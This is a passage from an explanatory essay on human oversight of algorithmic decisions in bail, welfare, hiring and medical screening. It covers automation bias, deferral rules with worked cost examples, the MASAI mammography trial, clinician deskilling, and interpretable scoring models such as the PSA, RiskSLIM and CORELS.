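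Albright's explanation is that judges who followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature that designed it if someone they released committed a violent crime. The judges' behaviour fits this explanation, though nobody asked them about their motives. Judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, which widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

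American judges are also unusually free to disagree. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes Immigration and Customs Enforcement officers who almost never released someone against a recommendation to detain, and suggests that they may lack independence. Judges in criminal cases have rejected more than half of such recommendations. The review's reassuring finding about over-reliance may therefore have little bearing on a benefits officer or a junior recruiter, whose position is closer to that of the immigration officers.

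### Catching errors and copying them

Staff at child-welfare hotlines decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. At one agency that gave staff a risk score, a technical fault sometimes showed them the wrong one. De-Arteaga and colleagues first reported on the fault in 2020, and Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used it to study whether staff override a tool more often when it is wrong. After the agency introduced the tool, staff decisions moved closer to the algorithm's assessments. But staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score misstated the risk.

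Staff generally used the advice but resisted it where it failed, as an agency would want. They could do this probably because they had the caller's allegations to compare with the score. The fault also left the rest of the case information intact. An error in the family's records would have been harder to spot, because it would have both distorted the score and misled the staff.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 University of Washington study, Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job applicants. Without advice, or with neutral advice from a simulated AI, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one racial group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases.

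These participants could not have detected the bias from the files, because every applicant was a reasonable choice. The bias was visible only across many decisions, so a recruiter who reviews one shortlist at a time could read each file carefully, agree with each recommendation for a good reason, and still pass on the system's racial preference in full. An employer can find the bias by counting who gets selected.

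In other experiments, people used advice too little. In a 2019 study by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw an algorithm's prediction. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they changed their answer in 7 per cent of cases. Green and Chen (2019) found that advice made participants' predictions more accurate, but still much less accurate than the algorithm's own. In a related experiment, participants could not tell how accurate they or the algorithm had been, and did not adjust their reliance to the algorithm's performance. Under-use and automation bias can therefore have the same cause, because people who cannot tell good advice from bad will reject some good advice and accept some bad advice, however cautious they are.

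Giving people control over an algorithm can make them more willing to use it without improving the results. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova had 292 online participants choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Participants preferred the algorithm about two-thirds of the time, and this preference rose by seven percentage points if they could adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, so their involvement lowered accuracy. The experiment was small and little was at stake, but it is relevant to any agency that offers human review partly to win public acceptance.

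### Combinations against the better half

In the meta-analysis *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 studies that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was a Hedges' *g* of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If the better performer averaged 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a combination with this *g* would average 67.7.

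This is a demanding comparison because a combination can do better than people alone and still do worse than the AI alone. On average, the combinations in these studies did outperform people alone. Which comparison matters depends on the decision. An agency considering giving its caseworkers a score should compare their decisions with and without it, as the Dane County trial did. If an agency could lawfully automate a decision and is considering adding a reviewer, it should compare the reviewed system with the system alone.

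The average also combines two opposite effects. People and AI together did better than either alone where people were the stronger of the two, but adding people made the results worse where the AI was stronger. The second effect is expected from the condition *h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*) when the system's error rate *e* is low. The pattern has exceptions. For example, the Dane County judge seems to have been better than the PSA at avoiding unnecessary bail, but still gained nothing measurable from seeing it.

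Combining people with AI also reduced performance when the task was to make a decision, as it is in most bail, credit and benefits cases. Combinations did significantly better when the task was to create something, and Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t* gives text and images as examples. The studies appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they offer little evidence about how a caseworker would handle a current language model that drafts the decision and its reasons. Editing such a draft may feel like creative work to the employee, although the claimant still receives a decision.

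### Green's case against oversight policies

Lawmakers often allow an agency to use an algorithm only if a person oversees its decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills and official guidelines of this kind. Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight achieves its aims. When they did cite research on how people use algorithms, they usually expressed doubts about that use, mostly that people rely on algorithms too much.

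Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Even so, the promise of a human check makes an agency feel safe adopting a tool it might otherwise have rejected as inaccurate or unfair. If the tool then harms someone, the vendor and the agency can blame the employee who made the final decision, so in Green's view the policy itself can put the employee in Elish's moral crumple zone. An ineffective safeguard can therefore be worse than none, because it removes the pressure to fix or abandon the tool.

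In Kentucky, blame moved in the other direction, from the judge to the recommendation. One difference is that the legislature had publicly told judges what to do with lower-risk defendants, so a judge who complied could point to the legislature's instructions. An officer lacks that protection when the agency calls the software "advisory" and says that the officer decides.

Green's first claim is too strong. The Dane County judge avoided unnecessary bail, the hotline staff noticed wrong scores, and a few of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues beat the algorithm they overrode. The evidence does support a weaker version, that no agency may assume its reviewers help. Angelova and colleagues studied professional judges with full authority to override, and nine in ten still did worse than the algorithm. All of these judges would have satisfied a law that requires only that reviewers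 be qualified and free to disagree.

There is less evidence for the second claim, that oversight makes flawed tools acceptable. Sele and Chugunova's participants became more willing to use an algorithm once they could adjust it, but they were choosing help with a prediction task, which is very different from an agency deciding whether to buy a fraud detector. Australia's Robodebt scheme fits the argument better because it ran for three years with human checks that were often only nominal.

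Green proposes two-stage "institutional oversight" of government algorithms as an alternative to banning them or letting them run unsupervised. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the algorithm violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, the agency could not use it even with a human reviewer. The agency would then publish the justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

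The Dane County trial shows what such evidence might look like and how long it can take to gather. Randomisation lasted 30 months, and the plan allowed two years to follow up each case. On the interim results, the PSA would fail Green's test because the judge did no better with it. Supporters could object that the judge did no worse either, and that a small benefit might appear once all the cases are in. But Green's rule puts the burden of proof on the agency, so this uncertainty would keep the tool out. That seems right for a tool that recommends more cash bail than a judge would impose. It is more debatable where existing decisions are poor, since rejecting an algorithm leaves people subject to officials' untested judgement.

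The best defence of individual review is that a tool approved for its average performance can still get one person's case wrong. Even a tool with an excellent record can work from a mistyped entry, and someone has to open the file to correct it before payments stop. Green himself cites the philosopher Reuben Binns's view that some decisions need human judgement because they involve ethics and context. Testing a tool before adoption cannot settle whether a particular claimant had a good excuse for missing an appointment.

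This defence supports giving reviewers cases in which they have information the system lacks, as the hotline staff did, but it offers little support for asking them to monitor the whole system. Reviewers could not have seen the racial bias in the hiring experiment from any single file, and they cannot easily distinguish a cut-off that is too low from a run of difficult cases. The institution is responsible for finding those faults, and Green's second stage depends on outsiders being able to check whether it has looked for them. Public approval could become a formality, like a reviewer's signature, if outsiders have no access to the model and its results.

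## Dividing cases between people and machines

Having a person check every output of an accurate system is slow and can add more mistakes than it removes. An agency can instead let the software decide some cases and pass the rest to a person. A deferral rule determines which cases go to the person.

### When to hand a case over

Suppose a wrong decision on a benefit request costs £400, whether the agency refuses an honest claimant or pays a dishonest one, and a caseworker's review costs £20. If caseworkers get 10 per cent of such requests wrong, sending one to them costs 0.10 × £400 + £20, or £60 on average. The software should keep the request only if its own expected cost is lower, which here means a chance of error below 15 per cent. In general, it should defer when

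*mC* > *qC* + *r*

where *m* is the software's chance of error on this case, *q* is the person's, *C* is the cost of an error and *r* is the cost of a review. Dividing by *C* gives *m* − *q* > *r*/*C*. The person has to be better than the software by more than *r*/*C*, here five percentage points.

If the software estimates a 3 per cent chance of fraud, it pays, at an expected cost of £12. At 30 per cent, paying would cost £120 on average, so a caseworker gets the request. At 90 per cent, the software refuses by itself, because only one such refusal in ten would be wrong. Few agencies would want the software to refuse alone at 90 per cent, and it does so here only because the example assigns the same cost to wrongful payments and wrongful refusals. If a wrongful refusal instead costs £1,000 and caseworkers' mistakes average £50 per request, a review costs £70 in all, and the software may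 refuse alone only when the chance of fraud is above 93 per cent. Setting a high enough cost for wrongful refusals has almost the same effect as requiring a person for every refusal.

The software's uncertainty is not enough reason to defer to a person, who may be just as uncertain. The table divides 1,000 invented requests into four kinds, using the original costs of £400 and £20.

| Kind of request | Number | Software errs | Caseworker errs | Saving per review |
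|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 2% | 5% | −£32 |
| Irregular earnings | 150 | 20% | 10% | £20 |
| Conflicting records | 100 | 35% | 10% | £80 |
| No usable records | 50 | 45% | 42% | −£8 |

If the agency has enough caseworkers, it should pass them the 250 requests in the two middle rows, which would save £11,000. The software does worst on requests without usable records, but a caseworker with the same empty file does hardly better.

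If the caseworkers can take only 100 requests, the agency should rank requests by how much reviewing each one saves and give them the 100 with conflicting records, which saves £8,000. Ranking by the software's uncertainty would put the 50 requests without usable records first and save only £3,600. The agency should also consider how long each review takes. If conflicting records take 30 minutes and irregular earnings take ten, a caseworker on a fixed salary prevents £3.33 of errors per minute on conflicting records and £4 on irregular earnings, and should start with irregular earnings.

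A fixed capacity for human review also makes each claimant's treatment depend on who else applied that day. The same request might go to a human reviewer on a quiet day and get an automatic decision on a busy one. To avoid this, the agency has to employ enough people for the busy days or make some claimants wait.

### Learning the rule from past decisions

The agency in the example knew how often its caseworkers err on each kind of request, but a real agency would have to estimate this from records. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues proposed a method for this called "learning to defer", which trains the model and the deferral rule together.

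Training a model and its deferral rule together helps because the model need not be accurate on cases it will pass to people. For example, an agency might have 500 salaried and 500 self-employed applicants, and a simple model that can fit both groups moderately well or one group very well. Trained alone, the model gets 85 per cent of each group right. Caseworkers get 95 per cent of the self-employed right but only 80 per cent of the salaried. If the agency adds a deferral rule to the finished model and sends the self-employed to caseworkers, 900 of the 1,000 decisions are right. If it trains the model and the rule together, the model can be fitted to the salaried alone and might get 95 per cent of them right, which brings the total to 950.

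*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) treats deferral as an extra label, beside ordinary ones such as "pay" and "refuse". A wrong answer from the model costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. Choosing the extra label costs

*c* = *α* × (1 if the person errs, otherwise 0) + *β*

where *α* is the weight on the person's errors and *β* is the fixed cost of asking. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.05, this is the rule from the benefits example, in units of £400.

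The number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly. Training changes a model's weights in small steps, and a small step usually leaves the count unchanged, so the count does not show which direction is better. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) replaces the count with a smooth function that extends cross-entropy, the standard training measure for classifiers. This function is consistent, which roughly means that minimising it leads to the best deferral rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

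In one method, the model divides 100 per cent among the possible decisions and "defer", which sends the case to a person, and picks the one with the largest share. Each past case raises the share of the correct decision, and also raises the share of "defer" if the person got that case right. Suppose that of 100 similar past requests, 70 were fraudulent, and caseworkers judged 80 correctly. Ignoring the cost of review, the weights are 70 for "refuse", 30 for "pay" and 80 for "defer". The shares are then 39, 17 and 44 per cent, so the system defers. If caseworkers had been right only 60 times, "refuse" would have the largest share.

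The method requires both the person's decision and the right answer for every past case. Welfare agencies often have only the decisions. If an agency treats its caseworkers' decisions as the right answers, the caseworkers will appear to have made no mistakes, and if the review cost is low enough, the system will learn to defer almost every case to them.

### Where deferral fails

If a model reported a 5 per cent chance of error when the real chance was 25 per cent, the rule would let it decide a case that a person should see. Overconfidence is most dangerous with unfamiliar cases, since the model has few similar examples to estimate its error from. EDPS warns that systems often cannot assess their own limits, and that even a system that detects high uncertainty may have no way to hand the case to a person. Its example is Babylon Health's symptom checker, used in a British general practice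 service. In 2018 the health regulator raised concerns about it, including cases where it had missed serious conditions such as heart attacks.

A rule can also stop working when the population or the software changes. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a sepsis-detection model that was already in clinical use when independent researchers tested it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it ranked the patient with sepsis higher only 63 per cent of the time; guessing would achieve 50 per cent. An agency that changes its application form or starts serving a new group should therefore re-estimate both error rates.

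Reviewers also differ in skill. A rule trained on the average bail judge in the study by Angelova and colleagues would withhold cases from the few judges who could improve on the algorithm and send cases to many who could not. Some recent methods address differences among reviewers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who change over time, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for distributing work among experts when some of their past decisions are missing.

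Successful deferral can make the estimates it relies on out of date. Once the software handles the routine requests, caseworkers spend the whole day on difficult ones and may tire sooner, so *q* may be higher than the old records suggest. They also stop deciding routine requests, so the agency cannot tell whether a person would now do better on those. It can keep this information current by sending caseworkers a few routine requests at random.

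### One reader or two

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used software to decide which scans needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to standard double reading.

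*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a commercial program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans with scores from 1 to 9, and two read scans with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more, but radiologists switched these marks on only at the end of the reading. They could refer difficult scans to a consensus meeting, and they always made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for further tests.

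The last three rows of the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which reports the final results, and from the university's announcement of those results.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
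| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings, yet found 29 per cent more cancers (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51 per cent) with almost the same number of false positives.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing, either between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if its rate of interval cancers was at most 20 per cent higher than under double reading. The measured rate was 12 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the method passed. The headline "Fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's *AI support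 in breast cancer screening* overstates this result, because the difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance.

Finding more cancers is also not always a benefit, since some tumours would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the 76 additional cancers were invasive, mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. They found no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer, which is the most likely to be harmless. That is encouraging, but Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

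The trial changed both the number of readers and the help they received, so it cannot show how many of the additional cancers were due to the marks. In two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, a single radiologist's reading with AI found only 4 to 5 per cent more cancers than double reading did. Hernström and colleagues suggest that differences in the software and in how it fitted into the work might explain the gap. They showed radiologists the score to encourage them to recall women more readily when cancer was likely and less readily when it was not. The radiologists still used their own judgement, recalling 38.9 per cent of women whose scans were in the highest-risk 1 per cent or so, although their instructions were to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false.

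Keeping one radiologist on every scan was probably essential. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that, in a separate set of women, the version of Transpara used in the trial scored 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening as 10, the top score. If nobody had read the lower-scoring scans, screening would have missed the other 13 per cent. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent, so the same cut-off selects different scans after an update.

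Hospitals can also use AI as an extra check without removing a human reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Scans that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This keeps the radiologists' readings independent of the AI but saves them no reading time.

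### What happens to the reviewer's own skill

Every deferral rule assumes that people will still be good at the cases they get. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that they may not be. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible polyps while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, then used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction.

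Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the software made the doctors less focused when it was off.

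However, the centres' workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to see more patients from the waiting list, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) considers this omission important and also doubts that statistical adjustment removed all the differences between the patients in the two periods.

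With the software on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the 28.4 per cent they achieved before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have made AI look better than it is, because exposure to it had already weakened the doctors' unassisted work. But a change that affected every examination, such as the heavier workload, would produce the same pattern. After adjustment, the gap between AI-assisted examinations and those before AI was not statistically significant.

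In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and found no lasting loss of skill. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, and had no significant gain or loss after it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any effect may fade after people stop using it.

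The Polish arrangement is closer to deferral, because a caseworker who handles deferred requests works beside the software every day. In the benefits example, if caseworkers' error rate rose from 10 to 16 per cent, the threshold for deferral would rise from 15 to 21 per cent. Requests with irregular earnings, on which the software errs 20 per cent of the time, would no longer be worth reviewing. The medical evidence does not establish that caseworkers will become less accurate, but an agency can detect such a decline by having them decide some cases without the software.

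### Designing the review step

Telling reviewers to be careful is not enough, but agencies can change the procedure instead. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. In another trial in Sánchez's review, wrong advice misled even doctors with training in AI.

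Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the advice. MASAI did something similar by hiding the marks, though not the score, until the end of the reading. The record then shows how well reviewers perform unaided and how often the advice leads them to change a right answer to a wrong one. The main drawback is the time it takes to work through every case in full. Reviewers may also stick to their first answer, as participants did in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues.

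A second approach is to interrupt the reviewer with a prompt or a delay. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs on 199 people in 2021 and found that participants relied on wrong advice less than when they were simply shown an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so busy staff may look for ways around them. An extra minute per review adds about 17 hours of work for every 1,000 reviews.

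Test cases with known answers show whether reviewers are catching errors, as planted weapons do in airport screening. Estimating a reviewer's catch rate precisely requires a fair number of these cases. If a reviewer catches 40 out of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 30 and 50 per cent. At five minutes each, 100 cases take a little over eight hours per reviewer. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots an absurd file may still miss a plausible one.

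In random double review, a second person decides a sample of cases without seeing the first decision. Reviewing 5 per cent of 1,000 cases this way takes about four hours at five minutes per case. Frequent disagreement reveals unclear rules or inconsistent reviewers, but two reviewers can also agree on a wrong decision. If each misses one error in five and their mistakes are independent, together they would miss only one in 25, but a misleading document in the file is likely to lead both to the same mistake.

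None of these methods finds mistakes in cases that never reach a reviewer, so the agency also has to check a random sample of the cases that the software decided alone or ranked below the cut-off. Checking 300 cases takes 25 hours, and if none contains a mistake, the true error rate is very likely below 1 per cent. This works only if someone can recognise a mistake from the file. A lender can find out whether it is wrongly refusing people only by lending to some applicants it would otherwise refuse and bearing the losses when they do not repay.

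### What welfare, hiring and bail lack

MASAI's researchers could check the results against laboratory reports on tissue samples and a regional cancer registry. A woman's cancer was eventually found whether or not the radiologist had recalled her. Employers, courts and welfare offices cannot check their decisions as fully because they face the same selective labels problem as the Dane County researchers.

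The consequences of a high score also differ. In Sweden, it gave a woman a second expert reader. In a fraud system, it can delay a payment and start an investigation, so the extra attention harms the people the software gets wrong. A welfare office could come closer to the Swedish arrangement by having one caseworker decide every claim and using software to select the refusals that most need a second opinion. But Swedish screening already paid for two readers and could save money by dropping one. An office with one overworked caseworker per claim has no second reading to cut, so this arrangement would cost it more.

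How much AI helps also depends on the task. A radiologist can check a mark against the image to see whether there is a lump. Sánchez found that AI helped doctors with such narrow detection tasks. In the review's one randomised trial on open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment is more like open-ended diagnosis, and the evidence may not be in the file.

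Agencies could run their own randomised trials of dividing cases between people and machines. Swedish researchers set an acceptable margin in advance, randomised more than 100,000 women and waited two years for the most important result. The Dane County trial shows that courts can randomise too, and large welfare agencies have enough cases for a trial. Agencies would still have to give reviewers the evidence behind a score, just as radiologists have the image.

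## Models simple enough to read

Reviewers can check a score more easily if they can see how it was calculated. An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow, and it may be as short as a table of points. Many developers build a complex model and then use a separate method to explain its output, which is called a post hoc explanation. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions they should usually build an interpretable model instead.

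### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin begins by arguing that when a second, simpler model is used to explain a black box, the explanation must sometimes be wrong. If the simpler model always matched the black box, the organisation could use it instead. If the two agree on 90 per cent of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

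An imitation that matches nearly all of a black-box model's predictions can still misstate the reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in American data, so an imitation could reproduce most of the predictions by using race. Defendants would then be given race as a reason for their predictions, although the original model never used it.

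Rudin's next premise is that a readable model is often as accurate as a complex one when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age, income and past convictions. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms they tried differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team improved its predictions more by reading the models to find and correct faults in the data.

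Rudin concludes from these premises that anyone who wants to use a black box for a high-stakes decision should have to justify doing so. She suggests banning black boxes for certain decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The argument depends mostly on its premise about accuracy. If a readable model makes no more mistakes than a black box, an organisation can use it without losing accuracy, and its staff can check the calculation. But many patients would accept a poor explanation in return for a better diagnosis, so flawed explanations would not be enough reason to reject a black box that made far fewer mistakes. Rudin says she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. That is one researcher's experience, although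 it covers health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. She concedes that readable models take more expert time and harder computation to build.

### Adding up points

The judge in the Dane County trial saw scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a readable model of the simplest kind. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide for courts, gives all nine factors and their weights. The table shows how the PSA scores an invented 22-year-old man arrested for shoplifting. He is awaiting trial on another charge, has one conviction for a misdemeanour (a less serious crime), and missed a court hearing eight months ago. A dash means the PSA does not use the factor for that outcome.

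| | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No prior felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No prior violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No missed hearing before that | 0 | – | – |
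| No past sentence to jail or prison | – | 0 | – |
| Points | 4 of 7 | 7 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Result | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 | No violence flag |

His lawyer can see at once that the pending charge matters most. Without it, his score for a new arrest would fall from 5 to 3. If police had arrested him just after his 23rd birthday, it would be 4. The definitions matter as much as the points. The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) counts a charge as pending while the defendant is in a deferred prosecution programme, but not if a diversion programme took the case before prosecutors filed charges. Two young men who did the same thing could therefore differ by three points because their counties handle first offences differently.

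Risk scores are not probabilities, and the same score can correspond to different outcome rates in different places. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) followed 10,872 felony cases in two New Mexico court districts. Of the defendants who scored 5 for a new arrest, 34 per cent had a new arrest or charge before their case ended, compared with 8 per cent of those who scored 1. Among defendants with the highest score for missing court, 51.5 per cent missed a hearing. *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) reports a rate of 43.2 per cent for the same group in Oregon. The gap was wider for felonies alone, since the New Mexico cases were all felonies and only about 35 per cent of Oregon felony defendants with the highest score missed a hearing.

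Each court system writes its own matrix to turn scores into recommendations, so the points alone do not determine what happens to the defendant. In Multnomah County, judges use the result only to decide how closely to monitor people they release, from no contact to weekly phone calls. Anyone who wants to understand a decision needs the local matrix as well as the published points.

Publication also lets researchers test individual weights. The PSA gives up to four points for missed hearings in the past two years and only one for older ones. When Severson and colleagues fitted two machine learning models to their data, older missed hearings ranked as the most useful predictor of attendance and recent ones among the least useful. Such rankings can mislead when factors overlap, so the weights may still be right, but the result gives New Mexico good reason to check them.

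Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the PSA's developers apparently chose the weights by logistic regression, a standard method that fits a weight to each factor, and then rounded the results to whole numbers. Rudin warns that models made by rounding tend to be inaccurate. For example, if three factors each have a true weight of 1.4 and the developer rounds each to 1, someone with all three gets 3 points instead of 4.2. RiskSLIM, an algorithm by Berk Ustun and Rudin, avoids this by searching directly for the best whole numbers. It allows each factor between −10 and 10 points and minimises

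(1/*n*) Σ ln(1 + exp(−*yᵢsᵢ*)) + *λk*

Here *n* is the number of past cases, *sᵢ* is person *i*'s total points, and *yᵢ* is 1 if that person was later arrested and −1 if not. *k* is the number of factors with nonzero points, and *λ* is the penalty for each. The first part of the formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. Someone with a total of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum if an arrest follows and 2.13 if it does not.

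RiskSLIM keeps the model short by adding *λ* to the average penalty for each factor the model uses. Suppose the best model with five factors has an average penalty of 0.580 and the best with six has 0.574. If *λ* is 0.01, the totals are 0.630 and 0.634, so RiskSLIM selects the five-factor model. If *λ* were 0.001, it would select the six-factor model.

The search is hard because ten factors with 21 possible values each allow about 17 trillion combinations. RiskSLIM replaces the curved penalty with flat surfaces that never lie above it, which makes the problem easier to solve and gives a lower limit on the penalty. It can discard any group of combinations whose lower limit is worse than the penalty of the best model found so far. Rudin says it takes a few minutes with a moderate number of factors, regardless of the number of cases. Before using RiskSLIM, one of her collaborators had spent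 months trying to build a medical questionnaire score by hand. For predicting arrest within three years of release, RiskSLIM produced a model with five factors, each worth one point or minus one.

### Rules in a fixed order

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that staff read from the top, stopping at the first that fits. CORELS, an algorithm by Elaine Angelino, Rudin and colleagues, produced this list from records in Broward County, Florida:

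1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The man from the PSA example has one prior offence, so the list predicts no arrest. If the county counted his pending charge as a second offence, rule 2 would apply and the prediction would change. A man of 19 with no record at all gets a prediction of arrest, while a woman of 19 does not. Readers may find that unjust, and they can see exactly which line to object to. (Rudin notes that the model can do without sex. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research that leaving it out may overstate women's risk.)

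CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises the share of past cases it gets wrong plus *λ* times the number of rules. With *λ* at 0.01, each extra rule has to correct at least 1 per cent of the cases, or 70 people out of 7,000. Older methods add one condition at a time, choosing whichever helps most at that moment. Rudin says they may end up with 200 conditions where five would do.

CORELS compares whole lists of rules, but it can rule out most of them without evaluating each one. Suppose the best list so far has a total of 0.34, and three particular rules already misclassify 32 per cent of all the cases. Every list that begins with those three rules has a total of at least 0.35, because later rules cannot change the outcome for people to whom an earlier rule has applied, so CORELS can skip all of these lists. On the Florida data, it took under a minute to find the best list and prove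 that no other was better. The proof applies only to those past cases and the conditions the developers supplied, so the list could still do worse on new defendants.

### Adding up curves

Points and rules treat people on either side of a line very differently. The PSA gives two points to someone aged 22 and none to someone aged 23, although nobody becomes much safer on a birthday. An additive model replaces the points for each factor with a curve. The explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft researchers developed from work by Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and colleagues, is the best-known recent type, and Amsterdam chose it for its welfare model. Its formula for a yes-or-no outcome is

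ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β* + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fⱼₖ*(*xⱼ*, *xₖ*)

The left side is the log-odds, which expresses the probability *p* in a form that lets separate effects be added together. The constant *β* sets the starting level, *fⱼ* is the curve for factor *j*, and *fⱼₖ* is a small grid for a pair of factors that matter jointly. During training, the algorithm makes a tiny correction to one factor's curve, then to the next, and cycles through the factors thousands of times.

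In an invented bail model, *β* is −1.4, which corresponds to a 20 per cent chance of a new arrest. The curve for age starts at 0.7 for a 19-year-old and falls to 0.4 at 23, zero at 35 and −0.6 at 55. If every other factor contributes nothing, the chance of a new arrest is 33 per cent at 19, 27 per cent at 23, 20 per cent at 35 and 12 per cent at 55. A reader can see what the curve adds at any age. A sudden bump at 40 would be a reason to check the data for errors.

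This kind of model is harder to understand than nine lines of points. With 20 factors and ten pairs, a reader must study 30 charts, and a defendant could not work out the total in their head. Additive models can still compete with complex ones. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation and won a prize. According to Rudin, interpretable models did as well as black boxes on the contest's data.

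### Why a simple, accurate model may exist

It is not obvious why short models should keep up with complex ones. Rudin's answer relies on the Rashomon set, named after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. It contains all the models whose error is within a small margin of the best:

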